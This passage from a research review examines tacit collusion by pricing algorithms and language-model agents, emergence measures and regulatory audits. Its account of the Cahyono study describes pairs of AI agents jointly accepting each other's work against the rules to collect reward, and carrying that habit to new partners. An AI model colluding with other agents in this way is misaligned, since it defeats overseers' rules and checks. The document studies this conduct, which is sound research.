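Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Profits were higher than expected from the members' single-model markets when the mix included Gemini, except when all four models were present, and lower in the other mixed markets. None of these seven differences is significant on the paper's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons, although the difference for all four models is significant on a second test. The difference for Gemini with GPT changed sign between two batches of runs.

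The models' pricing habits may explain why Gemini matters. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped changing them, so market prices tended to stay at the level they had reached by then. GPT sellers never stopped adjusting their prices, and two of them were enough to keep most markets from settling.

Testing each model in isolation could have revealed these opening prices but would have been a poor guide to later ones. DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average, at 2.74, but ended much lower. GPT opened lowest, at 1.87, but had the highest prices of all when it faced only copies of itself. To predict the outcome, we would also need to know how each model adjusts its prices.

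Gemini helped raise prices but gained less from them than its partners did. In markets with DeepSeek, Gemini's sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. Because of that small difference, each DeepSeek seller earned more than each Gemini seller, by 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

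The incentive view doesn't easily explain this. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time. Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. If its three rivals had stayed at the monopoly price, a seller could have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by making a large cut, to 1.50. A defender of the incentive view can still argue that the sellers ignored cuts of a cent or two but would have responded to a large one, and these figures don't rule that out.

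The models' response rules explain the results better than a general effect of diversity does. But a response rule also depends on how the seller uses the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using language models to set prices. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw a summary and chose only a set of probabilities every 25 periods moved toward competitive prices. So a firm that changes this set-up has in effect replaced a member of the market, even if it keeps the same model.

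### Humans among AI sellers

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) studied mathematically what happens when a human replaces an AI seller, in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*. In each period, N sellers with no costs compete for one sale by setting prices of up to 1, and the seller with the lowest price makes the sale. The AI sellers' strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the human uses a no-regret strategy.

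Suppose all the AI sellers charge 1 and share the sales, so each earns 1/N on average. If anyone charges less, the AI sellers all switch to 1/N permanently. An AI seller has no reason to cut its price, because afterwards it could earn at most about 1/N per period, the same as before. A human who experiments with lower prices triggers the switch, then learns to charge just under 1/N and makes every sale. The market price drops from 1 to about 1/N.

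Cleverer threats leave the price somewhat higher, but only up to a limit. Consider a seller that earned 1/N. In equilibrium, it couldn't have gained by adopting the human's strategy, so the human earns no more than 1/N in its place. By the no-regret property, a fixed price of p wouldn't have earned more than that either. The lowest rival price can therefore be above p at most 1/(Np) of the time. Adding up these limits over all prices from 0 to 1 shows that the average market price is at most

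(1 + ln N)/N.

The limit is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.60 for four and 0.33 for ten. Collina and colleagues prove a limit for any case where the human replaces a seller that earned no more than the median, and this limit shrinks at the same rate. With M humans, the market price is at most M/e^(M−1), whatever the other sellers do. This maximum is 0.74 for two humans and 0.09 for five.

There are two exceptions. In some equilibria, the most profitable seller charges slightly less than 1 and makes every sale, because threats keep the others at 1. A human who replaces that seller also learns to charge just under 1, so the price hardly changes. The price can also stay near 1 if the AI sellers know about the human and choose new strategies in response. The original threats had to stop any AI seller from gaining by switching to the human's strategy, but once a human has taken over, the AI sellers can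 let the human do well.

These results start from the incentive view's assumptions, so that view can predict both fragile and stable collusion. But they give only upper limits on prices. With two sellers, a price of 0.85 is still possible after a human replaces one of them, so the theory doesn't explain why margins stayed flat when only one of two petrol stations adopted software. Collina and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments with people. In two of them, prices rose as more sellers used AI, and in a third, prices in mixed markets could fall below those in all-human markets.

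### Q-learners with new rivals

Q-learners allow a cleaner test of replacement, because a researcher can train many pairs and then swap partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the learning after training and randomly matched agents from different pairs. The average price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

Agents used to the same price did no better than those used to different prices, which rules out one defence of the incentive view, that two sellers' threats could be real but incompatible. If one seller punishes any price below 5 and the other is used to charging 4.5, the first will treat 4.5 as a cut and a price war will follow. Agents used to the same price should have avoided that problem. About 77% of the agents also undercut a scripted seller within four periods, even though it began at a collusive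 price and would have answered any cut with competitive prices forever.

On the learning view, the high price depended on the particular pairing of agents. As experimentation fades, each agent stops revising most rows of its table. A new rival soon leads it to one of these rows, where it charges a price it never properly tested.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also found that collusion disappeared when agents faced new rivals and didn't return with further play. Calvano and colleagues had earlier tried the same exchange with learning switched on. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. The results probably differ because agents whose tables no longer update can't adapt to each other.

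Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion could survive a change of partner if each agent saw only its own last price. Once such an agent has stopped learning, it can't react to its rival, so it can't punish a price cut. Threats therefore can't explain the form of collusion among Q-learners that carries over best to new partners.

Another experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* paired a language model with a trained Q-learner. Prices ended only 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner's table was fixed and 8% above it when the Q-learner kept learning. The paper's explanation is that a Q-learner can't interpret a language model's attempts to cooperate. But trained Q-learners do about as badly with unfamiliar Q-learners, so the low prices may not be due to the partner being a language model. The runs also lasted at most 1,000 periods, far fewer than Q-learners need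 to adapt to a new partner.

### Language models with new partners

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested whether language models carry a shared bad habit to a new partner. Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs and then accept or reject each other's result. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading the complete record of its partner's work, but the messages are too short to contain it. Obeying the rules therefore means always rejecting. Accepting usually earns more, because agents get points for correct verdicts. Cahyono counts a pair as colluding when both accept anyway. (This isn't tacit collusion in the sense used for sellers, since there are no prices and some pairs openly agreed to accept.)

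Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and restarted from it several times, making a different change each time. The experiment used 15 histories for each of three models. Every row of the table except the last shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
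| Unexplained 10-point penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the breach | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward ends, and a fresh agent replaces one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| How often the remaining agent still accepts in that case | 73% | 99% | 56% |

The penalty is weaker evidence against the incentive view than it looks, because the pair was still better off colluding. An agent earned 10 points for judging its partner's work correctly and another 10 when its partner judged the agent's work correctly. If both had done their work properly, each earned 20 points when both accepted, or 10 after the penalty, and nothing when both rejected. Ending the reward is a better test, because accepting then earned nothing and still broke the rule.

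When one agent was replaced and the reward was gone, the newcomer never accepted, so the pair stopped colluding at once. The remaining agent usually went on accepting, though in two of the models it did so less often than with its old partner. It had kept part of its behaviour despite the change of partner, which Q-learners don't seem to do. A Q-learner's table lists actions to take after particular prices, whereas a language model's memory can contain a lesson that applies to any partner, such as that a summary is good enough.

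A smaller test with GPT-6-Luna suggests that this lesson came from the reward. When the agents could remember only their last five rounds, collusion faded as the rewarded rounds dropped out of memory, but it continued when they had their full history. Agents with the full history resembled a Q-learner that keeps an outdated estimate because nothing corrects it. This result favours the learning view.

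While the reward continued, collusion often returned after a replacement. It re-formed within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 respectively when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, even when both agents were new. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs. A group-level description is useful here because we can expect most pairs that include an experienced colluder to end up accepting, without knowing which model the newcomer is. The incentive view predicts much the same, because the reward still favoured accepting, but it doesn't explain why one experienced agent made collusion return faster.

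These habits may be less persistent in other tasks. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had ended nearly stopped the collusion. The one pricing test was small and gave an unclear result. In three markets where two GPT-6-Luna sellers had reached prices around the monopoly level, prices stayed there in all 30 later periods with the original sellers, but in only 9 of 30 after a new seller replaced one of them. The replacement broke up the collusion by raising prices further, because the new sellers opened near the price ceiling.

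Cahyono also ran five small auction markets in which the sellers could read a public record of past trades. Prices stayed stable even when all the sellers lost their memory, because the sellers read the last price in the record and matched it. Anyone with the record could have predicted the next price without knowing who the sellers were. But prices were clearly above the competitive level in only one of the five markets. The incentive view also predicts these stable prices, because each seller had just one unit to sell per period and so could not have gained by undercutting.

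## Whether the group carries information its members lack

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a test that needs only a record of what the members did, whereas replacing a member takes an experiment. They complain that researchers speak of "emergence" whenever a team outperforms its members, without any standard others could use to dispute the claim. Under their criterion, a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergy about an outcome that matters for the group's task. Synergy is information about an outcome that is available only from several members taken together.

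### Splitting information between two members

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a seller is equally likely to charge 5 or 3.75, seeing its price gives us 1 bit. A tip about the price that is right 90% of the time gives us 0.53 bits, and a tip that is right half the time gives us nothing. (Formally, our uncertainty about a quantity is −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of its possible values. Mutual information is the average amount by which this falls.)

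Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information two members give about an outcome into four parts: redundancy, information unique to the first member, information unique to the second, and synergy. Redundancy is information that each member carries separately. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with our two eyes. We can still see colour with either eye closed, so information about colour is redundant, but the depth we perceive by combining two views is synergistic.

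The parts add up as follows:

- first member alone = redundancy + information unique to the first
- second member alone = redundancy + information unique to the second
- both together = redundancy + both unique parts + synergy

These three equations have four unknowns, so we usually need an extra rule that fixes one of the parts. Two extreme cases don't need this rule, as long as no part can be negative.

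Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and the outcome is whether their choices match. Knowing one agent's choice doesn't help predict the outcome, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. The redundant and unique parts are therefore all zero. The two choices together determine the outcome, so the whole bit of information about it is synergy.

Now suppose two sellers always charge the same price, 5 in half of all markets and 3.75 in the rest, and the outcome is the market's price. Either seller's price gives the full bit of information about the outcome, and the other price adds nothing. The equations then imply that unique information and synergy are both zero, so the whole bit is redundancy.

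### A score for the whole group

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simpler measure for larger groups. It needs a group variable, any quantity we can calculate from the members' current states, such as the average price.

score = (information the group variable gives about its own next value) − (sum of the information each member gives about that value)

The group variable can't predict its own future better than all the members together can, because we calculate it from them. Without synergy, the members together provide at most the sum of the information each provides alone. If the group variable provides more information about its future than that sum, some of the information must be synergistic.

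Suppose the price set by the two sellers who always match also stays the same from one period to the next in each market. The common price then gives 1 bit of information about its next value, and so does each seller's price alone, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1. With ten such sellers, it would be 1 − 10 = −9. The table compares this pair with two others.

| What the two sellers do | Group variable | Its information about its next value | Each seller's information | Score |
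|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the same lasting price, which is 5 in half of the markets and 3.75 in the rest | The common price | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Take strict turns at charging less | Whose turn it is | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| In half of the markets, toss a coin each period to decide who charges less; in the rest, toss it to decide what both charge | Whether the prices differ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Steady parallel pricing is the standard picture of tacit collusion, and it doesn't count as emergent on this measure. The fault isn't in the simplified score, because the full split also finds no synergy. Nor does the measure separate the incentive view from the learning view, since either can account for the first row. (If every market had settled at 5, all the figures would be zero, because we learn nothing from observing a price that never varies.)

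Rotating roles can count as emergent only if the rotation is irregular. When sellers take strict turns, one seller's price is enough to tell whose turn it is now and whose is next. Under the lottery in the last row, each seller's prices look like coin tosses, and a lasting pattern appears only when the two sellers' prices are compared. Similarly, in Rosas and colleagues' main example, every digit in a string changes at random, but whether the number of 1s is odd or even tends to stay the same.

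The conforming agents studied by De Marzo and colleagues could keep an old opinion without remembering anything. They would score far below zero, because the group's opinion can be inferred from almost any one agent's.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for synergy in a game that rewards complementary roles. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know how many are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

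Suppose the target is 253. If all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If all ten then guess 26, the total is 260, which is too high. Agents that react identically will go back and forth forever, but seven guesses of 25 and three of 26 would solve the game. Earlier research found that groups of people solve it by settling into different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

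- **Plain.** The prompt explains the game and recommends guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible.
- **Persona.** Each agent also gets a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind.** Each agent has a character and also gets an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

For most of the tests, Riedl reduced each guess to "high" or "low" and used the group's error, the total minus the target, as the group variable. The score, corrected for errors caused by short records, measured whether the group's error predicted its own next value better than the separate guesses did. Another test measured synergy in how pairs of agents' guesses predicted what both would guess next. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error, and whether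 all three predicted it better than the best pair did.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected score above zero | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Three agents predict it better than the best two | Slightly (p = 0.03) | No | No |

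Asking agents to think about each other made their guesses much better predictors of the group's next error. But Riedl found that three agents' guesses together gave no more information about that error than the guesses of the best two, and fewer groups showed synergy between pairs. The instruction therefore seems to have aligned the agents more than it created synergy. Riedl describes the resulting group behaviour as stable but informationally redundant. The agents also differed from each other more consistently under this prompt. For example, some kept guessing higher than others.

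The evidence for synergy is weaker than it looks from the p-values. On the group-error score, only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant, although about 5% should be significant by chance even if no group has synergy. The significant results come from pooling hundreds of groups. Some corrected scores were as high as 4.9 bits, which is impossible for the true score because a group variable with two values can carry at most 1 bit. The correction must have failed badly for those groups, probably because they played only a few rounds.

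Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl therefore asked whether synergy and redundancy predicted which groups would succeed. Groups that do badly play for longer and have more time to develop synergy, so he measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only. He also adjusted for the 23% of groups that finished sooner. Neither predicted success alone, but their combination did (p = 0.014). He estimates that each increases the benefit of the other by 27%.

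This makes sense for the game, because the agents all need to move in the direction the feedback calls for, but not all by the same amount. Still, Riedl randomly assigned the prompts, not the synergy, so something else about the successful groups could explain the result. Riedl also tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy, and the result just missed significance (p = 0.053).

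Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, rarely succeeded. The others did better with characters than with the plain prompt:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Telling the agents to think about the others added little or nothing to the effect of the characters, and it seems to have made Qwen3 worse. Qwen3's agents tended to reason in circles about what the others were doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

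### Synergy between strangers

Two unconnected sellers can get a positive score. Suppose two sellers in different towns each toss a coin once to choose between 5 and 3.75, then keep that price forever. Take their average price as the group variable. It has three possible values, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so it carries 1.5 bits. Because the prices never change, the average also predicts its own future value perfectly. Each seller's price gives 0.5 bits about the average, so the score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

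The synergy here comes from defining the group variable as an average, which nobody can work out from only one of its two numbers. The group variable in Riedl's experiment is also a sum, so agents with stable habits of guessing high or low could raise the score without coordinating.

Riedl and Rosas's criterion makes synergy necessary for emergence but not sufficient, so they need not call the strangers emergent. But Rosas and colleagues treat a positive score as sufficient. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of such measures, does not treat a positive score as definitive proof. Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to show that synergy comes from interaction by comparing the record with a shuffled version. Riedl made several such comparisons, including one with simulated agents that search for the number without coordinating, and the results depended on the method. When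 he sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and subtracted what the simulated agents would have done, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy between pairs. When he subtracted a simple time trend instead, all the other groups showed it and the theory-of-mind groups did not.

### Disagreement about redundancy

The strangers also show a problem with the full split. If the outcome is both of their next prices, as in Riedl's tests of pairs, it contains 2 bits, and each seller gives us a different one. It would be natural to count each seller's bit as unique and find no synergy. But the measure of redundancy that Williams and Beer proposed counts 1 bit as redundant, because it depends on how much each seller tells us and not on whether they tell us the same thing. By the equations, neither seller then has any unique information, and the other bit has to be synergy.

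Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) explain in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* that this example led many researchers to reject Williams and Beer's measure soon after it appeared. Researchers have since proposed at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on which is best. They have also proved that some of the properties they want from a measure of redundancy are incompatible, so no definition can have them all.

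Riedl used Williams and Beer's measure for his main test of pairs. As a check, he used a second measure that sets redundancy equal to the information from whichever member provides less. Both measures give 1 bit of synergy for the strangers. Riedl and Rosas now recommend a second measure that can give a different result from the first, which the one Riedl used as a check can't do here. Comparing the groups with shuffled data helps only to the extent that the shuffling preserves each agent's own habits.

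Definitions also give different results in more ordinary cases. Suppose two sellers each pick the high or low price at random, and customers pay the lower of the two. The sellers' prices together provide 0.81 bits of information about what customers pay. Under Riedl's second measure, 0.5 bits of this is synergy. Riedl and Rosas describe another definition, which counts only what we could learn about the outcome from a message that reveals neither seller's price, such as "their prices match". Under that definition, the synergy is 0.31 bits.

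The score avoids this dispute because it doesn't require a definition of redundancy. But it depends on the choice of group variable. For the sellers who toss coins each period, the score is 1 if the group variable is whether their prices differ, but only 0.07 if it is the lower of the two prices, which matters more to customers.

The result also depends on what counts as a member. We could describe the same two sellers by the first seller's price and by whether the second seller matches it. "Whether the prices differ" would then be a fact about one part, and the synergy would disappear. Mediano and colleagues accept this and think a theory of parts and wholes should have this property. A market divides naturally into sellers, but the parts are less obvious when one company runs several copies of a model that share a memory.

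### Synergy that the score misses

A negative score doesn't rule out synergy, because the score subtracts redundant information once for every member that carries it. Suppose n sellers share a lasting price level, which any one of them reveals, and a lasting pattern, which only all of them together reveal. The level and the pattern each carry 1 bit. The group variable that records both gives 2 bits about its own next value, and each seller gives 1 bit about that value, so the score is 2 − n. With ten sellers the score is −8, even though the pattern provides 1 bit of pure synergy.

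Rosas and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulation of ten flocking birds, with the flock's centre as the group variable. When the birds did not avoid each other, the centre's path was highly predictable, but it could be predicted so well from the individual birds that the score was negative. The score was positive only when the birds avoided each other moderately.

Calculating the full split would solve this, but the number of parts grows from 4 for two members to 18 for three and 7,828,352 for six. Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation intractable for six or more members. Riedl therefore studied pairs and triples within his groups of ten, at the risk of missing patterns that appear only in larger subsets.

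### Joint information and irreducible facts

Even a reliable finding of synergy wouldn't show that a fact about the group is irreducible to facts about its members. In the matching game, anyone who sees both choices knows the outcome. Rosas and colleagues build this into their theory by requiring that the group variable add nothing to a prediction once we know the complete state of all the members. They say that their theory concerns predictive power, not explanation, and is unrelated to strong emergence as Chalmers understands it. They add that their simplest examples aren't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because a shortcut gives the result without running them.

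Synergy shows that we can't learn everything about the outcome by observing the members one at a time. Most individualists can accept this, since their explanations already include the relations between members.

The members may already have the information. Riedl's tests represent each agent only by its latest guess, but each agent also remembers being told after every round whether the total was too high or too low. The two-valued group variable records roughly the same thing. If we counted this feedback as part of an agent's state, each agent would carry most of the group variable's information, and much of the synergy would become redundancy.

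We also can't use synergy to tell when a group-level explanation is useful. Such an explanation works well for Douglas and colleagues' identical bandits, yet Riedl and Rosas stress that clones can provide only redundant information. The strangers in different towns have a positive score, but nothing about them calls for a group-level explanation.

A record of prices also doesn't show how a synergistic pattern arises. The sellers who toss a coin to decide who charges less might be watching each other or following the same outside signal. Causal abstraction compares models by what they predict about interventions, and Mediano and colleagues note that their measures, too, need data from interventions to support causal conclusions. To tell which explanation is right, we could force one seller to charge 5 when the coin called for 3.75. The other seller would change its own price in response if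 it was watching, but not if it was following the signal.

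## Whether inspecting one firm can show collusion

A high price is a feature of a market, but a court can act only against particular firms. To hold firms responsible for a high price, competition law usually requires an agreement between them. If two programs raise prices without one, a court may find no violation, even though customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Several economists and computer scientists therefore want authorities to examine each firm's program or pricing data.

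### Why courts look for an agreement

The main US law against price-fixing is the Sherman Act of 1890. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, describe how courts narrowed its reach. Rulings in 1939 and 1946 found that firms had colluded illegally without an explicit agreement, but more recent decisions require one. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Judges may still infer a conspiracy from parallel prices if further evidence suggests that the firms didn't act independently.

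One reason for the requirement is practical. Judge Breyer wrote in a 1988 case that parallel pricing is undesirable but that courts have no workable remedy for it, because they can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) argues that programs that collude without human intervention do not violate the Sherman Act. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) argues that the European Union's ban on anticompetitive agreements has a similar gap.

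A pricing tool that competitors share is easier to fit into existing law, because it can serve as a channel of communication. The US Department of Justice relied on this argument when it sued RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to landlords (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*). The department alleged that the landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. The same argument would fail against two firms whose separate Q-learners receive only public prices.

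Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, criticise measures that try to stop algorithms from exchanging information even implicitly. They count among these the laws that California and New York passed in 2025 and a bill introduced in the US Senate that January. They prove that, in some games, a broad class of algorithms can't learn to respond well to others without generating useful information about them.

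Suppose a seller has three options, which earn 0.5, −1 and 0 in each of the first 100 periods. The rival then changes its behaviour, and the options earn −1, 1 and 0 in each of the next 100. No option earns more than zero overall if the seller uses it throughout. A seller that learns well takes the first option until the change, then moves to the second soon enough to finish with at least 50. Its choices therefore carry information about its rival. This is an argument against banning all implicit information, but not against rules on confidential data. Hartline and colleagues also favour closer scrutiny of shared suppliers.

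### Judging the strategy instead of the price

Harrington proposes prohibiting pricing programs that have certain properties, whatever price they reach. Since he defines collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments, an obvious target is a rule that punishes rivals for cutting their prices. An authority could look for such a rule by reading the program or running it on invented price histories, neither of which it can do with a manager's mind.

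The table shows how this test could work for three programs in the two-seller market. The first is a punisher, which answers any price cut by charging 3.33 forever. The second is a responder, and the third is a bandit algorithm that has settled on a price of 5 and doesn't observe its rival.

| Invented history | Punisher | Responder | Settled bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers have always charged 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
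| The same, except that the rival charged 3.75 once, ten periods ago | 3.33 | 3.75 | 5 |

Only the punisher's price depends on the old price cut. A history with a price cut in the last period would be less useful, because the responder would respond to a price of 3.75 by charging 3.44, which is hard to tell from a punishment.

The settled bandit passes inspection, even though two such bandits charge customers the same price as two punishers. Sellers that misjudge demand because their prices rose together also pass. An authority could extend the prohibition to programs that ignore rivals or stop experimenting, but software for a seller with no competitors ordinarily does these things too. Inspection under Harrington's approach therefore works well in a market where the incentive view is right, but finds little where the learning view is right.

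Inspecting a firm's program also has practical problems. According to Hartline and colleagues, reading the program is expensive, may expose trade secrets and reveals little if the program is a neural network. Running it can cover only a small fraction of the possible histories. A firm could also write a program that behaves differently during a test, as Volkswagen did to pass emissions tests.

### Measuring what a seller could have earned

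In their 2024 paper, Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that needs neither the program nor its strategy. They treat a seller as non-collusive if its prices were close to the most profitable reply to market conditions, including its rivals' prices. The measure is calibrated regret, also called swap regret. For each price the seller used, the audit takes all the periods in which the seller charged it and finds the one replacement price that would have earned the most in those periods, holding the rivals' prices fixed. So

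calibrated regret = sum over the prices used of (share of periods at that price) × (average gain from its best replacement)

A seller that charges 5 against a rival at 5 earns 25 but could have earned 28.1 by charging 3.75. Its regret is therefore 3.1 a period. If both sellers charge a common price of p, the regret of each is

(3p − 10)²/8.

Each seller's regret is zero at the competitive price of 3.33 and rises slowly at first as the price increases. At a price of 4, the sellers have achieved 64% of the possible profit gain, but each has a regret of only 0.5, or 2% of its profit. How much collusion the audit detects therefore depends heavily on how much regret the authority tolerates.

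A weaker measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which this misses collusion. One seller can recognise customers who value neither product above 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, because any single price would lose the first group or reduce its profit on the others. But whenever it charged 0.66, it would have earned more by charging 0.60, so its calibrated regret is positive.

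The 2025 refinement shows that external regret can fail as a test for collusion even if nobody has private information. A seller can steer a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm to high prices in a substantial share of periods. Both sellers earn more than in any competitive equilibrium, and neither has any lasting external regret.

In simulations of a standard pricing game, *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) found that two common algorithms with low external regret reached competitive prices. But the paper also proves that low external regret is compatible with arbitrarily high prices, so an authority can't rely on it as a standard. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends that regulators require low swap regret.

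### The data one seller must supply

For each period, the seller reports the price it charged, the amount it sold and the probabilities with which its program chose among the possible prices. The authority needs to know how much the seller would have sold at other prices, which it estimates from the program's random experiments. It doesn't need the program's code or the rivals' prices.

Suppose a program charges 5 with probability 0.9 and 3.75 with probability 0.1, against a rival at 5:

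1. When the program charges 3.75, it sells 7.5 units. The audit records 7.5/0.1 = 75 as the estimate of sales at 3.75.
2. When the program charges 5, the audit records 0 as that estimate. The average estimate is therefore about 0.1 × 75 = 7.5, which is correct.
3. The audit estimates sales at 5 in the same way and gets about 5 units.
4. Replacing 5 with 3.75 would have gained 3.1 in 90% of the periods, so the program's regret is 2.8.

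The original audit works only if the program gives every permitted price some chance of being charged in every period. Hartline and colleagues removed that requirement in their refinement, since a seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices. For a price the seller had no chance of charging, the refined audit uses the least favourable assumption, which is that it would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller might have charged. If there is no such lower price, the audit uses the largest possible sales.

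A seller that never experiments can therefore fail the audit even if it competes. If it always charges 3.33 against a rival at 3.33, it sells 6.67 units. The audit assumes that it could have sold 6.67 units at 5, for a profit of 33.3 instead of 22.2. To pass, the seller would have to try higher and lower prices often enough to show that they earn less. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think the seller should have to supply evidence that it is competing.

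The authority also sets a tolerance, r. With enough data, a seller passes with high probability if its regret is at most r under these assumptions. It fails with high probability if its regret is at least 2r at every cost the authority considers plausible. Between these levels, neither result is guaranteed.

Guaranteeing this accuracy can take a very large amount of data. If the program with two prices could sell at most 10 units and the authority set r at half of the program's regret, the published formula would require about 6 million periods for 95% confidence, or roughly 12 years if the seller reprices every minute. Fewer periods might be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues recommend the audit mainly for online markets with frequent transactions.

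### What a pass or a failure means

The audit gives the same result for most known causes of high prices. Two sellers that charge 5 each have a regret of 3.1, whether they do so because they threaten each other, misjudge demand or never tried an undercut. This is an advantage over Harrington's approach if the aim is to protect customers. But failing the audit doesn't show which explanation is correct, or even whether the seller colluded. The GPT sellers that charged more than the monopoly price in *Who Leads and Who Collects* would probably have failed too, because they priced badly. Hartline and colleagues reply that a firm has no good business reason to use software that doesn't optimise.

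On the incentive view, a seller that fails the audit may have made no mistake. The audit calculates the profit from undercutting as if the rival would not react. Against a rival that punishes a cut forever, a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would lose about 50 in present value by undercutting. Another measure, policy regret, accounts for such reactions and would be zero for this seller. Hartline and colleagues reject it because they regard high prices sustained by expected reactions as collusion. In effect, their audit requires the seller to price as if its competitors won't react, and Breyer thought a court could hardly order a firm to do that.

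If every seller's regret falls to zero, prices above the competitive level can't last. But inspecting only one seller isn't enough, as the earlier example of pricing without threats shows. Seller A, which learned to charge 0.5 against B's random prices, passes because no other price would earn more. Seller B earns 0.125 but could earn almost 0.5 by charging slightly less than A, so its regret is about 0.375 and it fails. An authority that inspected only A would find nothing wrong, although A's customers pay 0.5 for something that costs nothing to produce.

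The largest gap concerns costs. The authority rarely knows a seller's true cost, so it calculates the regret for every plausible cost and uses the lowest result. If both sellers charge 5 in the two-seller market, an assumed cost of c gives a regret of (5 − 2c)²/8:

| Assumed cost per unit | Best price against a rival at 5 | Regret from charging 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 1.1 |
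| 2 | 4.75 | 0.1 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0 |

So if the authority thinks a cost of 2.5 is plausible, two sellers with no costs can charge the monopoly price and pass.

Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with Q-learners. One seller had a cost of 0.1, and the pair usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. This seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 for its true cost but only 0.003 for a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the Q-learner would fail the audit if the authority knew its cost but pass if 0.3 seemed plausible. Hartline and colleagues therefore think that an authority may have to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry. They also suggest requiring outside suppliers' software to record the cost the firm entered.

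Requiring experiments for the audit might itself lower prices, because independent experiments correct the kind of mistaken demand estimates that Baek and colleagues studied. It wouldn't lower them in every case, since the Q-learners in the simulation kept prices high while choosing at random 1% of the time.

### Acting on the market

An authority can also try to change the market without identifying which firm is at fault. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested public rules and sanctions on pairs of language models acting as firms that sell two products. The firms choose quantities, not prices, and the price of each product falls as total output rises. In earlier experiments with this kind of market, each firm came to specialise in one product and left most of the other to its rival.

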